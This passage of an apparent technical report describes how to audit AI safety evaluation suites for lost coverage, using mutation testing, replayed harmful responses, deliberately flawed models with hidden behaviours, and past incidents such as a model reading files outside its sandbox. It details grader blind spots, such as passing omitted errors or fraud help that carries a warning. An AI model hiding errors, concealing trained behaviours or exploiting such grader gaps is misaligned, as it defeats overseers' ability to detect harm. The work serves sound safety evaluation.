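Official guidance on versioning is still general. NIST, the US standards institute, announced an initial public draft of voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and asked for comments by 31 March. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the International Network's guide in July. That guide still cites the January draft and refers readers to it for more detail on writing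 evaluation code.

The Network recommends a consistent scheme such as semantic versioning, so that people can trace each result to the exact version that produced it. In its example, the first number changes after a significant redesign, the second after additions or adjustments, and the third after bug fixes. This scheme has the same weakness as the package versions in Inspect Evals, because a repair to a grader could change every score and still count as a bug fix. Inspect Evals' N is a better model for this purpose because it depends on an edit's effect on results rather than its size.

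Neither document focuses on the tests where silent coverage loss would be most dangerous. The NIST draft's introduction, as quoted in a comment from Princeton University, says the draft "focuses on using these evaluations to measure model capabilities", although many of its practices also apply to other properties. The Network's guide explicitly excludes tests of safeguards, of agents, and of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, though it notes that many of its practices also apply to agents.

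Developers could disclose much more without waiting for better guidance. Anthropic's September system card attributes changed scores to "routine evaluation updates". Anthropic could also have listed the version of each test, the edits since the previous card, the results of a bridging run and the risks for which coverage had fallen. A detailed list of weak spots might help people misuse a model, so a company could publish only the broad categories and give the full changelog to its outside evaluators.

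## Auditing a suite for lost coverage

A suite can lose coverage even if a team checks every edit, because small losses add up. An audit measures how much known harm the current suite still catches. It has four steps, which a team should take in order of increasing effort: compare the coverage tables of two versions, replay stored harmful responses, run models that are known to misbehave, and check the suite against past incidents.

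### Planting faults in programs and models

In mutation testing, software engineers check their tests by planting faults in a program. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, such as a deleted line or a "greater than" sign replaced by "greater than or equal to". Engineers then run the tests on every copy. The suite has caught a fault if a test that passes on the original program fails on the copy. A suite that catches 80 of 100 planted faults has a mutation score of 80%, and the 20 it missed show where it needs more tests.

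In a safety evaluation, the model takes the place of the program, so the planted fault is a harmful behaviour. The auditor can create a seeded case in two ways. Substituting a stored harmful response for the model's answer tests every step after the model answers. Running a deliberately flawed model also tests whether the items, prompts and environment still provoke the behaviour.

Mutation testing is only useful if a suite that catches planted faults also catches real ones. Andrews (2005) found that faults generated by a tool resembled real ones, while faults that people planted by hand seemed harder to detect. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) compared 357 real faults in five Java programs with 230,000 planted ones. For each real fault, they checked whether adding a test that exposed it to the developers' tests also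 helped to catch planted faults. It did for 73% of the real faults. Another 10% needed new or stronger kinds of planted fault, and the remaining 17% were of a kind that the method could not represent. A high score is therefore good evidence about most faults, but not about that 17%.

Researchers have begun to use the method on AI agents. *AgentAssay* (2026) plants faults by altering an agent's prompt, tools, model or context. Some of its changes, such as replacing a word with a synonym, should make no difference, so a good suite has to detect a missing instruction without failing the agent for every change in wording.

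Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, planted 1,084 faults, one at a time, in ten multi-agent systems. In a customer-service system, for example, one fault lifted the restriction that stopped the agent for general questions from changing seat bookings. They ran three simple test suites, which imitated a developer's quick check, a random sample of tests, and a test of whether each agent can do its job. In 177 of the faulty systems, at least one possible test led an agent to use a forbidden tool. The three suites caught 40% to 56% of these faults, compared with 49% to 72% of faults that changed how the agents worked together.

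Kahani and Bagherzadeh built the three suites by rule, so real suites may do better or worse. They report that the suites detected only 19% to 28% of deleted restrictions, but those misses matter less because deleting a restriction in their experiment didn't make the tool available. Safety suites probably miss lifted restrictions for the same reason these suites did. Ordinary tasks still succeed after a restriction is lifted, so only a test that gives the agent a reason to break the restriction will reveal the change.

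### Comparing tables and replaying responses

The auditor first compares the coverage tables of the two versions and looks for rows that have lost items. This step requires no model runs and finds deletions quickly, but it can't find items that are still in the table but no longer work.

For the second step, the auditor takes harmful responses from the archive and runs them through the whole current pipeline. Like regrading after a grader change, this tests the grader, but it also tests the code that extracts the answer, cuts off long sessions, combines runs and applies the threshold. If the grader checks an agent's actions as well as its words, a script has to repeat the recorded tool calls so that the database or file system ends up in the same state. A case counts as caught only if the flag appears in the final report.

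Each harmful case also needs a harmless counterpart, since a grader that flagged everything would catch every seeded case. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), which studies judges of mathematical reasoning, is a good model. It made five variants of each of 720 correct solutions, leaving one untouched and putting a different kind of error in each of the other four. One variant lacked the last quarter of the reasoning but kept the right answer, so a judge that looked only at answers would accept it. Because each altered variant has one fault, a miss points to a specific weakness. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) adds pairs that differ only in layout or phrasing, which a reliable judge should give the same verdict.

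Planted errors have exposed large gaps in existing graders. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, had a model insert medical errors of 13 types into otherwise unchanged answers. Twelve clinicians reviewed a sample, and in 80% of the reviews they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet on all three medical benchmarks in the study, the most common result was a tie between the original answer and the faulty one. In one example, the faulty answer recommended a hundred times the safe dose. On HealthBench, which did best, the original answer scored higher about 60% of the time, counting each tie as half a win, while scoring that ignored the errors would give 50%. Dosage errors were among those the clinicians took most seriously and the rubrics caught least often.

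The model that inserted these errors did not see the scoring criteria. This precaution is worth copying, because someone who writes seeded cases while looking at the rubric will mostly write cases that the rubric catches.

A small judge can do even worse. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a test with 493 pairs of responses, each with one meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it. A small Qwen model judged both correctly in 37.7% of the pairs, reversed the two verdicts in 17.8% and gave both responses the same verdict in the rest. Flaws in the responses may explain some of these errors, since another small model wrote them, although the researchers inspected them.

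### Running models known to misbehave

Replayed responses can't show whether the suite still provokes a behaviour, so the third step is to run both the old and new versions on models known to misbehave. A model without refusal training suits tests of refusals because it readily helps with harmful requests, but it may not deceive anyone. Old snapshots of a company's own models have faults that arose naturally, but these models may be too weak to finish a long task. To test for hidden or deceptive behaviour, the team usually needs a research model trained to behave that way.

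The model used for the audit should have a mild flaw. Suppose a maintainer cuts a row of the coverage table from 20 independent items to three, and the grader catches 90% of harmful responses. A model that misbehaves 80% of the time would almost certainly trigger at least one flag before the cut and has a 98% chance of doing so afterward. For a model that misbehaves 5% of the time, the chance falls from 60% to 13%. An auditor who used only the first model would conclude that the cut did no harm. If the only available model misbehaves often, the auditor should compare the number of flags before and after the cut, not just whether there were any.

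The team also has to use scenarios outside the suite to confirm that the model still has the flaw. Otherwise, a clean result could mean either that the suite missed the flaw or that the flaw is gone.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made this check on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. An investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times and made ten guesses about its behaviour each time. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the investigator could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% when it also had the best of the extra tools. These rates don't apply directly to a safety suite, because working out an unknown behaviour is harder than testing for one listed in a coverage table. They do show that a capable investigator that can only chat with a model will usually miss a flaw that is present and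 measurable.

The results for individual behaviours are more useful to a maintainer than the overall success rate, where large gains and losses can offset each other. Sheshadri and colleagues also gave the investigator transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool, using its default scenarios. The overall rate fell only slightly, from 35.5% to 30.9%. But the investigator found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, and a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64, down from 60.

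Smaller experiments have had similar results. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations found seven of ten planted behaviours. With only ten behaviours, the true detection rate for similar ones could be anywhere from 35% to 93%. Another Anthropic agent writes evaluations, and 88% of these measured what they were supposed to. Because the other 12% did not, a team that generates its items automatically should test them on flawed models before relying on them.

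### Checking the suite against past incidents

People write seeded cases for risks they already have in mind, so incidents found through user complaints, outside testing or monitoring of real use are a more independent check.

For each incident, the auditor should use the version of the suite from just before it happened, because the team has probably added an item about it since. The auditor first looks for a row in the coverage table that includes the behaviour, then for an item that creates the conditions in which it occurred. Finally, the auditor runs the incident's transcript through the grader. In software, Shi and colleagues similarly checked which later build failures a smaller test suite would have caught.

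The team should search its old transcripts as well as run the model involved on the old suite, because a rare behaviour may not appear again in a new run. Anthropic's testing partner searched its old transcripts after Fable 5.1 read files outside its sandbox.

A company may have only a few suitable incidents. If the suite would have caught four of six, the true share of incidents it would catch could be anywhere from 22% to 96%, so the reason for each miss matters more than the count. Known incidents are also likely to be the conspicuous ones, so a suite that catches them all may still miss incidents that are harder to notice.

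### An audit of 60 seeded cases

Suppose an auditor has ten seeded cases for each of six risks. Each case is a recorded session in which a model misbehaved, stored with the test item that provoked it. The auditor replays all 60 through last year's suite and the current one. If a suite no longer contains a case's item, the case counts as a miss unless another item creates the same situation.

| Risk | Caught by old suite | Caught by new suite | New misses |
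|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hides an error | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Help with fraud | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Help with hacking | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Influence operations | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Encouragement of self-harm | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Tracking and surveillance | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 57 | 48 | 9 |

The new suite misses 12 cases, including the three that the old one missed. The nine new misses involve only two risks.

To find the edit that caused a miss, the auditor replays the case on the version of the suite from halfway through the year's edits. The result shows which half contains the edit. The auditor then repeats the process within that half, and can find one edit among 16 in four replays. Finally, the auditor reverses that edit in the current suite to confirm that the suite catches the case again.

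| Risk | New misses | Edit | After reversing the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hides an error | 3 | The grader now flags only false statements, so reports that omit the error pass. | Suite catches all three |
| Agent hides an error | 1 | A maintainer deleted the only item in which the agent could alter a log. | Suite catches it |
| Agent hides an error | 1 | A shorter session limit cuts off the agent's final report. | Suite still misses it |
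| Help with fraud | 4 | The grader has a new exception for answers that include a warning. | Suite catches all four |

The suite misses the remaining case because of two separate edits. The final report in this case omits the error, so the new grader would pass it even if the session ran to the end. The suite catches the case only when the auditor reverses both edits. If the auditor had stopped searching after finding the first one, the suite would still miss it.

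Across both risks, nine cases went from caught to missed and none went the other way, which is strong evidence of a loss (p = 0.004 on McNemar's exact test). Neither risk reaches the usual 5% significance level on its own, with p-values of 0.06 for hidden errors and 0.13 for fraud. But reversing the edits brought the cases back, so the auditor can tell that the edits lost them without relying on these tests.

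The main uncertainty is how well the new suite catches harmful responses outside these 60. It caught six of ten fraud cases, which is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 26% to 88%. Even for self-harm, where it missed none of the ten cases, the true miss rate could be as high as about 26% at 95% confidence. For hacking, where it missed one of ten, the upper limit is 39%. If an edit had made the suite miss one in ten harmful responses about self-harm, it would still have had a 35% chance of catching all ten test cases.

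Adding cases lowers the upper limit on the miss rate slowly. As with replacement tests, the limit falls to 5% only after 59 cases without a miss for each risk, or 354 cases for six risks. The auditor also shouldn't report 48 out of 60 as the suite's sensitivity, because somebody chose the cases and they may overrepresent rare kinds of harm.

How much coverage the suite loses depends on how a future model behaves. All four fraud responses the suite missed included a warning, so if a model adds a warning every time it helps with fraud, the suite will not detect any of those responses.

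### Comparing with a distant baseline

If the nine misses had appeared one at a time over nine versions, each comparison with the previous version would have shown one new miss in 60 cases, and a reviewer could reasonably have accepted every one. Only a comparison with a much older version would have shown all nine together.

The auditor should compare the current suite with both the last version and a distant baseline, such as the version used for the last major release decision. The recent comparison makes it easier to find the edit that caused a loss, while the distant one shows the accumulated loss. The team has to keep the baseline, including its grader, in working order and should not replace it on a fixed schedule, because moving the baseline forward every month would hide a slow decline.

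An old version also has mistakes, and policies change. If the owner accepts a loss for a good reason, the auditor can mark the affected cases as retired and record why, so they don't appear as new misses in later audits.

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a benchmark whose answers keep changing. The benchmark tests how well AI systems verify claims in long research reports. When a system disagrees with an answer, it submits evidence, and a human expert or another AI system decides whether to change the answer. Over many updates, the benchmark could drift towards the tendencies of the systems that edit it.

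One safeguard is a hidden set of claims with verified answers, which makes up 143 of the 621 claims in the test set. The researchers planted an error in each of 120 of the 143. If the benchmark's answers to these claims get worse, its maintainers know that it is drifting. The second safeguard is a new review by human experts once AI-driven updates have changed about 5% of the benchmark's verdicts (47 of 944). The count is cumulative, so many small updates will eventually trigger a review even if each looks harmless. Huang and colleagues present the 5% limit as a policy and did not test whether another threshold would work better.

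A safety team could adopt both safeguards but should count the changed verdicts separately for each risk. In the earlier example of a 1,200-item suite, the 60 items for one harmful tendency were 5% of the total. An edit could reverse the verdict on all 60 without exceeding an overall limit of 5%.

The hidden set also showed that expert labels can be unreliable. Specialists with PhD-level training, working alone and in their own fields, judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. After three rounds of reviewing evidence from AI systems, they reached 90.9%. Checking a technical claim is harder than recognising most harmful responses, but the result is still a reason not to treat one person's label on a difficult seeded case as the truth. The planted errors were more reliable, since the experts agreed with 99.3% of the answers once the researchers explained how they had made the hidden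 claims.

### Who should audit, and how often

Someone who does not edit the suite should audit it. For most audits, a colleague from another team with access to old versions and full transcripts is enough. If the suite informs decisions to release powerful models, an outside evaluator should repeat at least part of the audit, because everyone inside the company has some interest in finding no problems.

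The cheap steps can be frequent. The table gives rough figures for a suite of 1,200 items:

| Step | When | Work involved |
|---|---|---|
| Compare coverage tables | After every edit that can change results | An hour or two of reading |
| Replay seeded cases | For every new version | 120 responses to grade, for 60 harmful cases and their harmless partners |
| Run flawed models | Before a major release, and after large changes to prompts or tools | 7,200 sessions, for three models on two versions |
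| Check an incident | Soon after it comes to light | About a day of reading for each incident |

A suite that changes quickly needs more than a fixed audit schedule, so the team should also start an audit whenever the changed verdicts for any risk exceed an agreed limit.

People then have to read the verdicts that changed, and a team may not have the resources to read them all. Huang and colleagues tested reviewing only some of the disputed answers. After three rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims was 76.2% when experts reviewed a random quarter of the disputes, 85.3% for half, 89.5% for three-quarters and 90.9% for all of them. Skipping a quarter of the reviews therefore lowered accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points, but skipping three-quarters lowered it by 14.7. A safety team that samples should still read every changed verdict on its most serious risks, because a random sample can easily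 miss a change that affects a single item.

### Objections to seeded cases

Planted faults may not resemble real ones. Farrow and colleagues acknowledge this about their medical errors, which they planted so they could keep the rest of each answer the same. The problem is probably worse for flawed models. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, the best tool found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on one group of models trained on documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned the same behaviours from example conversations. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites another finding that results from interpretability research on flawed models depend strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe. An audit that uses one recipe may therefore measure only how well the suite detects flaws produced by that recipe.

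Flaws planted before training may be more realistic than flaws made by editing a finished network. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) compared planted faults with 86 real faults in neural networks. For 56 of the real faults, the closest match, judged by which inputs exposed the fault, came from faults planted in the data or code before training. Direct edits to the finished network were closer for the other 30. Ties counted in favour of faults planted before training, which makes the difference look slightly larger than it was. The networks were also small enough to retrain many times, so the result may not hold for large language models. Still, it is a reason to prefer a model that learned its flaw in training to one whose flaw was created by editing its weights.

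The auditor can reduce the problem by using several training recipes and including old snapshots and real incidents. If the suite used to catch a realistic harmful response and now misses it, the suite has lost coverage, however unusual the response may be. Catching every seeded case is much weaker evidence that coverage is intact, because real misbehaviour may look different.

Maintainers may also tune the suite to the seeded cases, even without intending to cheat. They see which cases it misses, adjust the grader until it catches them, and take the new score as proof that the suite is repaired. Such tuning can be effective. When Farrow and colleagues added a scoring criterion for each type of planted error, the grader caught 90.6% of the fabricated evidence. But the criteria specified exactly what to look for, and the grader also flagged genuine studies as fabricated, especially ones published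 after its training data ended.

The usual remedy is to keep some cases hidden. Maintainers can use an open set to diagnose faults, while the auditor keeps a second set and reports only the number of misses for each risk. If the suite catches all 60 open cases but only 48 of 60 similar hidden ones, its maintainers have probably tuned it to the open set. Whenever the auditor has to reveal a hidden case to explain a miss, the auditor should move it to the open set and replace it with a new one.

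The objection that nobody can seed an unknown risk is harder to answer. The auditor can ask outsiders to write cases without seeing the coverage table, which may reveal risks the team overlooked. Open-ended checks can also find errors that no one listed in advance. Farrow and colleagues took 380 pairs in which the faulty answer had scored the same as the original under the rubric, and used a program to check each claim in the answers against search results. The program found the planted error in about 78% of the pairs. However, it also flagged claims as unsupported in 55% of the original answers, and nobody checked how many of those were real mistakes. A safety team using this method would need people to read many flags, most of which might be false alarms.
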